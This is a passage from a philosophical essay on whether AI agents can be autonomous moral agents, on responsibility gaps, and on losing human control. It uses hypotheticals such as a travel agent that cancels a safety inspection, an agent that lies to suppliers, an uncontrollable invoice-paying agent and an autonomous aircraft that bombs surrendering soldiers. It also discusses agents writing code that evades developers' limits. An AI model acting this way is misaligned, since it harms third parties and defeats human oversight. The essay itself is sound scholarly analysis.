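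If the builders fail, their machine will always need human direction and will not be the moral agent they wanted. If they succeed, they will have created a free and rational being to work for them, and Kant forbade treating such a being merely as a means. They would also owe it respect, rights and a standing like a human's. Tonkens assumed that machine ethicists would not want this.

Building a machine that is free in Kant's sense would also defeat the purpose of the project, because such a machine could sometimes act wrongly, and engineers in machine ethics want one that reliably acts well. Tonkens's example was a military robot that could not refuse sound orders to shoot. Its obedience would make it useful to an army but would also show that it was not free. White similarly objects to the "moral governor" that Ronald Arkin proposed for such robots. He thinks the phrase is close to a contradiction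 if "moral" has Kant's meaning, because an agent under a governor does not govern itself.

White accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that Kantian ethics requires people to create fully autonomous machines, and that people would then have to give those machines rights. He compares engineers to parents, who are responsible for how they raise a child and, to some extent, for what the child does.

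The comparison weakens the charge that the builders would be using the machine. A farmer who has a daughter partly to help with the harvest does not wrong her if he also loves her and lets her leave for other work. Kant's rule is against treating people *merely* as means. Building a Kantian machine for a purpose might therefore be permissible if its makers let it refuse that purpose. But a firm that buys a travel-booking agent wants its trips booked. This reduces Tonkens's dilemma to a practical conflict, because the more a machine governs itself, the less its owner can rely on it to do its job.

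### Intentions borrowed from designers

In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson based her version of the argument on intentions. She argues that behaviour counts as action only if the agent's own mental states, such as beliefs and desires, cause it. In her view, computers have intentions of a kind, but only because designers put them there. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) cites her argument that however independently computers come to behave, they will still owe their existence to people's choices and institutions.

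Johnson considers computers "moral entities", not morally neutral, because people build purposes into them and those purposes affect others. But a machine can do the same job as a person without having the same moral standing. In later work with Keith Miller, she compared a traffic light with a police officer directing cars at a junction. Cars stop for both, but only the officer can do right or wrong.

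According to Tollon, Johnson holds that the intentions of the designer and the user together wholly determine those of the machine. This is hard to believe of the travel agent, since neither the director nor the software firm intended it to cancel a crane inspection. Johnson could reply that they intended it to cut costs by changing bookings, and that this general intention covers the cancellation. That reply would fail if the agent had learned something nobody wanted. Suppose that people rated its answers during training and gave higher marks to quick ones, so it learned to skip checking whether a hotel had step-free access. The habit would result from human decisions without being part of anyone's intention.

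Tollon instead objects to Johnson's claim that human behaviour has a "mysterious, non-deterministic" aspect, without which morality would make no sense. This claim commits Johnson to libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and could not have it if earlier events fixed everything they do. Many philosophers, including Dennett, reject that view, so anyone who adopts Johnson's argument must first show that they are wrong. Behdadi and Munthe add that if moral agency needs only some mysterious element, engineers might one day build it into a machine.

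Johnson could give up the claim about free will and still hold that a machine's intentions are borrowed. She would then have to explain why those intentions can never become the machine's own, since people often make the intentions they pick up from parents and teachers their own.

### Values that the machine cannot examine

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, make the objection without relying on Kant or on libertarian free will. They treat autonomy as a spectrum. A remote-controlled car is not on it, a self-driving car is near the bottom, and some mature human beings are at the top. In their view, an agent must meet both competence and authenticity conditions to be fully autonomous.

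Critics argue that a self-governing agent must be able to form its own goals, change them and decide which matter most. They cite Harry Frankfurt, who thought that an autonomous person also has desires about her desires, as a smoker does when she wishes she did not want cigarettes. The agent must also have enough worthwhile options. Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but nobody would say that he directs his own life. By this standard, the travel agent gains little autonomy from having four hundred fares to choose from, since they are all ways of doing the same job.

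Finally, the agent must be able to examine and revise its values, which requires some self-awareness and attitudes such as self-respect. Formosa and colleagues think a language model cannot have self-respect, even though it can produce the sentence "I respect myself".

Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression. Some philosophers have argued that reflecting on one's desires is not enough for autonomy, because a woman may sincerely approve of her own obedience if everyone around her has always taught her that women should obey. AI systems likewise get their values from training and human feedback, which often carry human prejudices, and Formosa and colleagues think the systems cannot criticise and revise those values.

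The comparison with oppressed people is helpful, but oppressed people have some autonomy and sometimes come to reject what they learned. If AI systems resemble them, Fossa is wrong to see a difference in kind, and a machine could become more autonomous by getting better at examining its values. The comparison also fails in one respect, because oppression wrongs a person who had interests before anyone taught her to ignore them. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a being without consciousness cannot be wronged, so on their view a machine that lacks consciousness has not been oppressed.

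### Whether a machine must be able to feel

Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), she adapts the philosophers' idea of a zombie, an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without experiences. A moral zombie would behave like a moral agent but feel nothing. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain. In a program that feels nothing, a value is only a listed item with a number assigned to it.

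Véliz's argument, unlike the others, has little to do with where a machine's ends came from. A robot that could suffer would meet her main requirement even if engineers had chosen all its goals, though Johnson would still say that its intentions were borrowed. A machine that reasoned its way to its own principles without feeling anything might satisfy Kant but would not satisfy Véliz.

Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they still understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm. Véliz can reply that they know fear, grief and other kinds of suffering. The example shows only that a moral agent need not have felt the particular harm it is judging. A better test would be a person who had never felt anything good or bad, but such a person may not exist.

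Behdadi and Munthe discuss the more general difficulty that people can't observe one another's feelings either, and infer them from behaviour. Linda Johansson therefore proposed treating a machine *as if* it had the mental states that moral agency requires, once it shows the signs that people accept from each other. This would be reasonable for a robot that developed those signs independently. It is less convincing for language models, because they learned to write about pain from the writings of people who had felt it, and could describe a broken arm correctly whether or not they felt anything.

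### Design and upbringing

Human ends also come from outside. Powers compared a child's DNA to software and hardware, and the lessons of her upbringing to instructions from external sources. Floridi and Sanders made much the same point about genes and education. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that if outside origins ruled out autonomy, people would not be autonomous either. Step 3 of the argument is therefore false unless design differs from upbringing in some way that matters.

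Designers choose a machine's ends deliberately, which may set machines apart from people, but parents also choose ends for their children. A couple may raise their son from the age of four to take over the family bakery, and if he loves baking at forty, the love is his own. Designers also often fail to produce the ends they chose, and the agent that learned to skip checks would be an example.

A more promising difference is whether the learner can question or reject what he was taught. The baker's son learned to bake, but he also learned to read, met people who were not bakers and could compare their lives with his. If he came to hate the work, he could leave. Education usually gives a child some means of questioning it, even if her teachers don't want it to. Formosa and colleagues have this ability in mind when they require critical reflection, and Kant's version of autonomy also requires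 it. Differences in this ability explain why the child of a strict sect may be less autonomous than the baker's son, although both got their values from their parents.

Fossa takes another difference from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that a person carrying out someone else's purpose does so for purposes of her own. A human travel clerk saves the firm money because she wants her wages, likes her colleagues or hopes for promotion. She may not care about the firm's costs, but her work is part of a life she cares about. The AI travel agent has no further purpose that saving money could serve. This gives Figà-Talamanca the distinction he needed between the clerk and the AI agent, though it bears more on whether the agent governs itself than on whether it acts.

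Both differences make the objection more plausible, but they also make its conclusion less permanent. If machines are heteronomous because they cannot examine their ends or have no concerns of their own, a future machine that could examine its ends and had its own concerns might be autonomous, whoever built it. The European Group on Ethics reserved autonomy for human beings, but an argument based on what machines can't do supports the weaker conclusion that no machine built so far is autonomous.

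### Whether AI agents only follow programmed objectives

Some of the objection's premises are conceptual, such as the claim that autonomy requires ends of one's own, or that moral understanding requires feeling. Building better machines would not disprove these. Others are empirical, and critics have sometimes overstated them. For example, Formosa and colleagues write that AI systems work within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", and that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens or change their own behaviour.

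This is a poor description of the AI agents of 2026. Programmers train a language model on text and then on feedback, rather than writing a list of objectives into it, and they often cannot tell in advance how it will handle a new request. To complete one of METR's longer software tasks, an agent has to break the job into intermediate goals that nobody programmed, try something, read the error messages and try something else. It also learns during the task, in the sense that it stops using a method that has failed. This learning is usually shallow, because the trained model stays the same and the agent may have to rely on its own notes the next day.

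Agents could set their own goals even before 2025. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, did so, but only because its researchers had instructed it to discover as many different things as it could. Similarly, the travel agent decided for itself to write to a hotel chain, but it had not chosen the goal of reducing the firm's travel spending.

The objection therefore does not depend on the claim about rigid programming. It needs only the weaker claim, which is still true, that an agent's most general ends come from training and instructions. A longer time horizon does not count against this claim, since METR measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not who chose the task. An end that nobody wanted the agent to pursue would not be more its own for that reason. Similarly, if a hypnotist accidentally left a man with an urge to collect spoons, the accident would not make the urge more his own.

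It is harder to say whether agents can examine their values. A language model can criticise its instructions and may refuse to follow them, as when the travel agent won't invent receipts. The refusal shows that what the director wants can conflict with what the developer trained the model to do, but not that the model has judged between them by a standard of its own. A model that writes a good criticism of its training usually doesn't change as a result, because developers decide what it will learn next. This is the critics' best empirical point, but it depends partly on how companies run their models, which they could change.

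### A machine that would have to be ethical

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim accept that autonomy means more than running unaided, but they think this is a reason to want autonomous machines. Hooker first made the argument alone in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), and the two published a joint version in 2019. The 2018 paper defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by its physical causes, such as nerves or circuits, and by the agent's reasons for it. A hiccup has only physical causes, but a man who holds his breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason.

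A machine could pass this test. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When he asks why, it answers that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic has told it to avoid water. If he can regularly talk to the robot in this way, he may regard it as an agent, even if he knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. Where the program came from makes no difference, so Hooker would reject step 3 of the heteronomy argument.

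Hooker then argues that acting for reasons commits an agent to ethics. If a reason justifies what one agent does, it must justify the same act by anyone else who has that reason. A robot that lies because lying is convenient must therefore accept that everyone should lie when it is convenient. But if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer be convenient. Because the robot's reason is self-defeating, it cannot explain what the robot did. Hooker concludes that the lie was mere behaviour, that only ethical conduct is truly action, and that a fully autonomous machine would therefore be ethical.

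People would have duties to such a machine. Hooker says it would be wrong to throw the robot away because he wanted a new one, or to lock it in a cupboard against its will while he was on holiday. He could lock it up if it smashed the furniture whenever he was out, because he thinks unethical behaviour is not an exercise of autonomy, so stopping it does not interfere with anything that deserves respect. Hooker accepts these duties, although Tonkens assumed that machine ethicists would not want to have any duties to their machines.

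The argument's main weakness is that it reaches its conclusion largely by definition. A burglar who waits until a family has gone out, picks the lock and takes the silver has done something, and his wish for money explains it well. To say that he did not act, on the grounds that his reasons could not apply to everyone, gives "act" a meaning few people would recognise.

The argument also has a gap when it moves from people to machines. Hooker derives a duty to promote other people's happiness from the fact that each of us values our own. If I pursue happiness for its own sake, I must accept that it is worth pursuing for you. But he doubts that machines, as we normally think of them, have any welfare of this kind. A machine that did not value its own happiness could ignore everyone else's without inconsistency. It might keep its promises and never lie, yet have no obligation to cheer up a lonely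 customer.

Even if the argument succeeds, it offers little reassurance about the machines people are building, because they have functional autonomy and Hooker's conclusion is about a much more demanding kind of autonomy. An AI agent that lies to its owner's suppliers for a month is not truly autonomous by his definition, but the suppliers lose as much money as they would if it were.

### What part machines should play

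Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as giving reasons, sharing decisions and accepting blame, rather than whether machines are moral agents. After reviewing the debate, they found that philosophers used "moral agency" in so many ways that they were often arguing about different things, and that their theories gave little guidance to anyone deciding what to do with a machine.

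The finance director could begin on this without a theory of autonomy. She could ask whether the travel agent should be able to cancel a visit without a person's approval, and whether its explanation should be enough when a customer complains. She might reasonably let it explain a changed hotel but require an employee to answer for a cancelled inspection. John Sullins suggested treating machines somewhat like dogs trained for particular jobs. Behdadi and Munthe think children might be a better comparison for very advanced machines, since adults give children more responsibility as they grow up.

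Their proposal faces a difficulty they call the demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep machines out of these practices may also exclude some people, such as adults with severe intellectual disabilities, and loosening it to include all people may let in machines that there is no good reason to include.

The proposal also cannot avoid the older questions entirely. Suppose the travel agent sends the injured worker an apology. Whether the firm should have allowed this depends partly on how the worker would take it, which the firm can find out by asking him. But it also depends on whether a machine can be sorry, so Véliz's argument about feeling matters again. The director can still decide the more urgent question of who should approve cancelling an inspection without settling that argument.

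## The objection that nobody is responsible when the machine chooses

Suppose neither the finance director nor the company that built the travel agent imagined that it would cancel a crane inspection. Many people would still feel that somebody must be to blame for the worker's injury. Some philosophers argue that nobody is to blame in such cases, and that these cases will become more common as machines gain functional autonomy. They call this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm that seems to call for blame, but it would be unfair to blame anyone.

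### What blame requires

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for blame. Under the control condition, a person is to blame for an outcome only if it depended on her in a suitable way and she could have acted differently. A driver whose steering fails without warning does not meet it. The knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, requires that the person knew the relevant facts or ought to have known them. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle does not meet this condition. If the label was correct and she didn't read it, her ignorance was her own fault and does not excuse her.

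*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies these conditions to machines that learn. Matthias argues that the operator of an ordinary machine has control because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do. If she follows the manual and causes harm, she is responsible. If the machine does something the manual rules out, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

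Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias did not argue that the machine itself is beyond blame, but later writers did, and the full argument runs:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot always control or foresee what it does.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame them for some of the harm it causes.
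4. Blaming the machine makes no sense either.
5. Some of the harm therefore leaves nobody to blame.

### The executive on the 34th floor

One of Matthias's examples is an office tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. A fixed program would run the lifts badly because people's movements change from week to week. The controller therefore learns by trial and error, keeping whatever shortens the average wait. Matthias imagines that the controller leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses a lot of money.

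For example, a conference might fill the 34th floor for a week, so the controller learns to leave idle lifts there. When the conference ends, the controller has to try other floors to find out where people need the lifts now. The executive presses the button during one of these trials.

The building's manager gave no order that stranded the man waiting for the lift. The manufacturer wrote the learning method, but the controller learned the pattern it was following that morning from the traffic in the building. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the method will eventually bring the average wait close to its minimum, but it can't use that proof to predict what will happen on a particular morning. Its engineers couldn't have removed the error beforehand either, because a controller that learns by trial must be free to make errors. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the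 manufacturer for this delay.

Matthias regards the lifts as one stage in a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct every mistake. If she trains a neural network, what it learns is spread across a large set of numbers that she can't interpret directly, so she has to infer what it has learned by testing it. In genetic programming, she doesn't write the program she uses, because other software generates and selects it. If her program then runs on the internet or on Mars, she may not hear about a fault until it is too late to intervene. Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines and will have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

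The AI agents of 2026 only partly fit his description, because a developer can usually test the same trained model that customers will use, which the lift manufacturer could not do. But no developer can test an agent on every inbox and booking system it will be used with, so the knowledge condition is still hard to satisfy.

Matthias is too quick to dismiss statistical knowledge. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts ran close to their best performance, this would not guarantee against errors and so would not help to assign responsibility. But people are often held responsible for risks even when they can't predict the individual outcome. An anaesthetist can't tell which patient will react badly to a drug, but she should know how often it happens, warn her patients and keep the right treatment at hand. Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be at fault for failing to warn buyers,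 though he treats this as a separate matter.

### An aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Its sensors work, its orders are clear, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow considers whom an army could hold responsible instead, and rejects each candidate.

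The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. And the more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what the programmers wrote. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The military usually answers that the commanding officer accepted the risk when he sent the aircraft up. Sparrow thinks this is right for artillery, where the officer who orders the barrage is responsible for shells that land off target. It might also be right for a weapon that was called autonomous only because it was hard to predict. But armies want these weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well. Sparrow argues that if the aircraft really chose to bomb the soldiers, it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible for a choice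 he didn't control.

Sparrow holds that the aircraft itself could be responsible only if it were a fitting target of punishment, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. An army could lock a robot up or damage it, but Sparrow doubts that this would satisfy a victim's family, or that anyone would feel they had wronged the robot if it later proved innocent. A machine that could suffer in the required way would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a human soldier's, so sending it to war to spare human soldiers would defeat the purpose.

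Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He argues that killing people when nobody can be responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. Having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to remove that person as combat gets faster and enemies learn to jam the radio links.

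Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes enough decisions of his own to escape his commander's full control but is too young to be responsible for them. This comparison helps Sparrow less than he thinks. Most people would blame a commander who sent armed ten-year-olds into a village, and would blame him more because children that age can't be expected to judge whom to shoot. A grown man's parents escape blame for what he does largely because he can be held responsible himself. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for sending the children but not for each killing. Much of the later debate concerns how much that distinction matters.

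### What kind of responsibility is missing

An injured worker may want money for her medical bills, and she may also want to see someone punished. Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that philosophers had paid too little attention to the wish for punishment. Legislators can make a manufacturer pay regardless of fault or set up an insurance fund, so he thinks a gap in compensation is fairly easy to close, but neither measure makes anyone deserve punishment.

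Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit, and that robots will cause more harm as they do more of the world's work. But robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. People will therefore want retribution but have no proper target for it, a problem he calls the retribution gap. As evidence that people want retribution, he cites experiments in which they punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off. He also cites studies by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people matched punishments to how much blame an offender deserved, even when they claimed to care more about deterrence.

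Someone who believes in retribution on principle could say that no punishment is missing here, since nobody who deserves it has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that frustrated people may punish a scapegoat or lose respect for the courts. He also thinks the gap could make people more willing to listen to opponents of retribution. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the moral authority of the intuitions that make people want a culprit. Even if that challenge succeeds, people may still want one, so Danaher's practical concern would remain.

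Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem further. They think "responsibility gap" covers four different failures:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | An automated car has a crash that none of the people and companies involved could have predicted or prevented |
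| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who uses AI cannot explain her diagnosis to the patient |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A contractor cannot or will not say why its software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

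Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. Failures of accountability and active responsibility can occur when the harm was easy to foresee, and with machines that do not learn. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, accepts that these failures occur but denies that there is a gap in culpability.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, machines did not create the culpability gap either. Large bureaucracies have long had a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that none of them is clearly to blame for it. AI adds more companies to the chain and makes their joint product harder to understand. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new gap is just this old problem and the related question of whether groups can be responsible.

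Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also explain why one failure can lead to another. An engineer who expects to always have a good excuse has less reason to look for dangers. If nobody asks her to explain her work, she may not notice that she has stopped looking.

### Blame for using the machine

When someone has been careless, there is usually no culpability gap. Uber's engineers decided to leave their test car without automatic emergency braking, and one can ask directly whether that decision was reasonable. A better test of the argument is a case where everyone was careful.

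Suppose the director had forbidden the travel agent to cancel safety inspections and had tested it for three months on old bookings. To save a fare, the agent postpones a visit by a week. The firm's records list the visit as staff training. Nobody knows that the customer's crane has a hidden crack, which the visiting engineer would have noticed. Two days later the crane fails and injures a worker.

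Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that people who see a responsibility gap wrongly assume that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, when commanders can decide whether and where to use it. Schieman likewise grants that people who let lethal robots loose will, in an obvious sense, bear responsibility for what the robots do.

This is a good reply to the claim that people lack control. A man who lights a bonfire next to a dry field controls whether there is a fire, even though he can't control where the sparks land. He is to blame for the burnt field because he also knew, or should have known, that dry grass burns. The director controlled whether to use the agent, but she did not know about the crack and had no reason to suspect it, so there was nothing wrong with her decision.

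To be blamed for a harm, a person must have been able to foresee it specifically enough to take a precaution, though not in every detail. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, but he is still to blame, because he could have known that drunk drivers hit people and taken a taxi. Someone might object that the director could also have foreseen the harm in general terms, since she surely knew that the agent would one day postpone something that turned out to be important. But that knowledge gave her little to do that she hadn't already done, and if it were enough for blame, everyone who hired a clerk would be to blame for all the clerk's mistakes.

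Another option is to hold the people in charge responsible regardless of what they knew. Danaher discusses a proposal by Thomas Hellström to treat the senior managers of robot companies like military commanders, who are held responsible for what their troops do. If everyone knew the rule in advance, managers who entered the business would have accepted it, and they would have a reason to build in an off switch.

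Danaher cites General Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. The United States executed him after the Second World War for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A rule that people accept in advance can make it fair for a manager to pay or resign, but it can't make her guilty of something she had no way to prevent. Danaher adds that the rule would be hard to apply to robots built by loose networks of programmers with nobody in charge.

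### Too many responsible people

Sven Nyholm holds that machines act in collaborations led by people, a view List addressed as an objection to free will in machines. In 2018, Nyholm also used this view to reply to the responsibility gap, arguing that we should look for responsibility among the people who lead the collaboration. His argument undercuts the idea that a machine's choice breaks the connection between people and the harm.

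Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking whose goals a machine serves. Her example is a mental health monitoring app that, when the signs are unclear, overestimates the user's risk of self-harm and advises seeking help. She argues that the software alone can't explain this behaviour, which also depends on the designers' goal of encouraging people to seek help. If the app fails, the designers may be responsible, and perhaps also the doctors who thought it suitable for a particular patient.

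Popa's designers could have considered what might go wrong because they chose how the app would handle uncertainty, whereas the director made no such choice about the crane. The travel agent was serving her goal of saving money when it postponed the visit, which is a good reason for her to explain the accident to the worker, but not yet a reason to blame her. Similarly, a surgeon who leads an operating team is not at fault if her healthy assistant suddenly faints and knocks over a vital machine.

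Kiener (2025) accepts that AI makes responsibility difficult, but thinks this is because many people are responsible and it may be hard to decide what each should answer for. Kiener considers this a serious problem even though there is no responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes such a gap.

This describes many accidents well. Suppose the developer had ignored a complaint about postponed visits, the director had skipped half the trial period and the customer had missed the crane's annual service. Each could blame the others, but all would bear some blame. When everyone has taken care, however, many people can contribute to the harm without deserving blame for it. Kiener's view can cover that case only if people can be morally responsible for harm without being at fault.

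### Responsibility without blame

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, similarly argue that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility, not from advanced machines. If they are right, those who argue for a gap make the mistake of treating blame as the only kind of responsibility that matters.

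People already take responsibility for harm they could not have foreseen. When a gentle old dog bites a neighbour for the first time, its owner apologises, pays for the stitches and buys a muzzle. People would think badly of her if she only said that nobody could have known. Similarly, the director could visit the injured worker, explain what the agent had done and require it to ask before postponing any visit to a customer's site. This reply therefore works even when everyone took reasonable care, as long as the worker wants an explanation, help and a change in the firm's methods, and not someone's punishment.

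Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, would go further and give machines a share of the responsibility. They follow Dennett in treating responsibility as a social role meant to encourage good behaviour. The role comes in degrees and does not require free will or consciousness. The machine would be responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically, while people would be responsible for designing, supervising and updating it. After an accident, investigators would examine both the machine's and the people's decisions and try to prevent another accident.

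Their example of a machine suited to this role is a design by Gianfranco Basti and Giuseppe Vitiello. A financial trading program built this way would look for the most profitable trade that met set rules about where the money came from and went, then check its decision against ethical rules before acting. Dodig-Crnkovic and her co-authors also suggest that other AI systems could monitor such programs and alert people, since the programs may trade too fast for anyone to follow.

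One complaint is that sharing responsibility with machines dilutes it. Danaher points out that large teams of programmers build sophisticated robots, so blame for an accident is already spread thinly among them. Blaming the robot too would make this worse, because it can't deserve blame. If the travel firm decided that its agent was forty per cent responsible for the crane accident, the director's share would look smaller, but nobody would have taken on the agent's forty per cent.

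Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues try to prevent this by leaving ultimate responsibility for the whole system with people. They could add that sharing responsibility does not have to reduce anyone's part in it. If two removal men agree not to use straps and drop a piano on a passer-by, each can be fully to blame. But if people keep full responsibility, it is unclear what is added by giving the machine a share. Saying that the travel agent is responsible for booking trips safely seems to mean only that its makers should build it to do so and check that it does. That is worth demanding whether or not anyone has been at fault. Calling the machine "responsible" also risks making people feel less responsible themselves, a possibility psychologists have tested in experiments on delegation.

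### A gap that may not matter

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps may occur but that we need not worry much about them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended a related view in 2016, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci set out and criticise. Bridges sometimes collapse although their builders took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think people should accept the same of machines, provided that society reduces the total risk from the technology, keeps the risk to each individual as low as it can, and ensures that the machine fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

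An example from Matthias supports them. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, and each signal takes twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is to blame and that society bears the cost. He would have to explain why someone should be blamed for the executive's wait for the lift if nobody is to blame for the loss of the vehicle.

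Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people firmly intuit that someone should bear. One can therefore close a gap by finding more responsibility to assign or by concluding that the intuitive amount is too high. In the crane case, it is too high. A human clerk who postponed the training visit for the same reason would have been blameless, so replacing her with a machine hasn't removed anyone the worker could fairly have blamed.

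The same reasoning is harder to accept for Sparrow's aircraft, because a human pilot who bombed the soldiers would have been a murderer. If the aircraft is not a moral agent, it has committed no crime, and the deaths are more like deaths caused by a faulty missile. Sparrow would answer that this is what is wrong with sending it. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to a weapon that would typically leave nobody responsible. An army could name an officer in advance who must investigate each death and explain it to the family. That would give the relatives part of what Sparrow thinks they deserve, though the officer might have to tell them that nobody was to blame.

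Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to establish. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people are still arguing about what it means for AI. A company could call its precautions reasonable because nobody had yet agreed on better ones, and then describe whatever went wrong as unforeseeable.

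This is a serious objection, but the excuse becomes weaker each time someone uses it. Anyone who hears of the crane accident knows that a visit listed as training may also be a chance to spot a dangerous fault. If another firm has read about the accident and still lets its agent postpone such visits without asking the customer, its director can't say that nobody could have known.

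## The objection that people lose control

Suppose the finance director buys a second AI agent, this time to pay the firm's invoices, and tells the board in writing that she will answer for everything it pays. One Friday night it starts paying old invoices a second time, and by Monday it has sent suppliers £140,000 that the firm didn't owe. The board knows whom to blame, so there is no responsibility gap, but nobody in the firm knew how to stop the agent.

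The objection about control is separate from the one about responsibility. People can settle who answers for a machine even if nobody can direct or stop it. Conversely, a cleaner who could unplug the computer an agent runs on has some control over the agent but is not answerable for the payments it makes. Critics who raise the control objection mainly want to prevent harm, so they would object to an uncontrolled machine even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

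### Five levels of ceded control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user gives an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. They sort systems into five levels by what the language model determines and what people still determine. The last column applies their levels to invoices.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine | With invoices |
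|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | It summarises an invoice for a clerk |
| Router | When to take one path or another | How each path works | It sends fuel bills to one clerk and rent to another |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions to carry out | Told to pay, it fills in the payee and the amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | It checks the order, emails the supplier, then pays or waits |
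| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and it writes and runs new code | Nothing, on this scale | It writes a program to collect bank statements and runs it |

Mitchell and her co-authors then considered how fourteen values, including privacy, efficiency and safety, are affected as the level rises. They drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. Some risks exist at every level because language models produce false information. For other values, the benefits grow along with the risks. For example, an agent that takes more steps by itself can save more time, but someone may then spend hours fixing a chain of its errors.

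They conclude that risks to privacy, security and safety rise with autonomy. An agent with access to someone's phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details. Steps that are harmless individually could cause harm in combination. An agent that uses the same screens as a person could delete files or spend money on a stored card without setting off any alarm.

They would forbid only the fifth level. Up to the fourth, developers control what code the agent can run and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent writes its own code and might get around these limits in a way no developer foresaw. They also cite an incident in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people checked one warning system against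 another.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers want fully autonomous machines, perhaps to offset human error or help with hunger and climate change. They answer that people should keep some control over even the most capable system.

Their claim about risk is a reasoned judgement, since they did not count accidents at each level. The scale also measures who controls the program, not how much the program can affect. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but a tool-calling program that writes no code could do the same by filling in the wrong amount. An agent that wrote and ran code all day on a computer with no network connection could do much less damage.

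This matters more in 2026 than when Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper, because agents that do long software tasks now routinely write and run code. The paper also defines a fully autonomous agent as one whose code can go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the agent on the isolated computer. But then the isolation makes that agent acceptable, and it would do the same for an agent at any level of autonomy.

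Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) take the same position in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define fully autonomous AI differently, as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An invoice agent that wrote programs all night to carry out the director's instructions could be at Mitchell's top level without meeting this definition. Anyone drafting a ban would have to choose between the two definitions.

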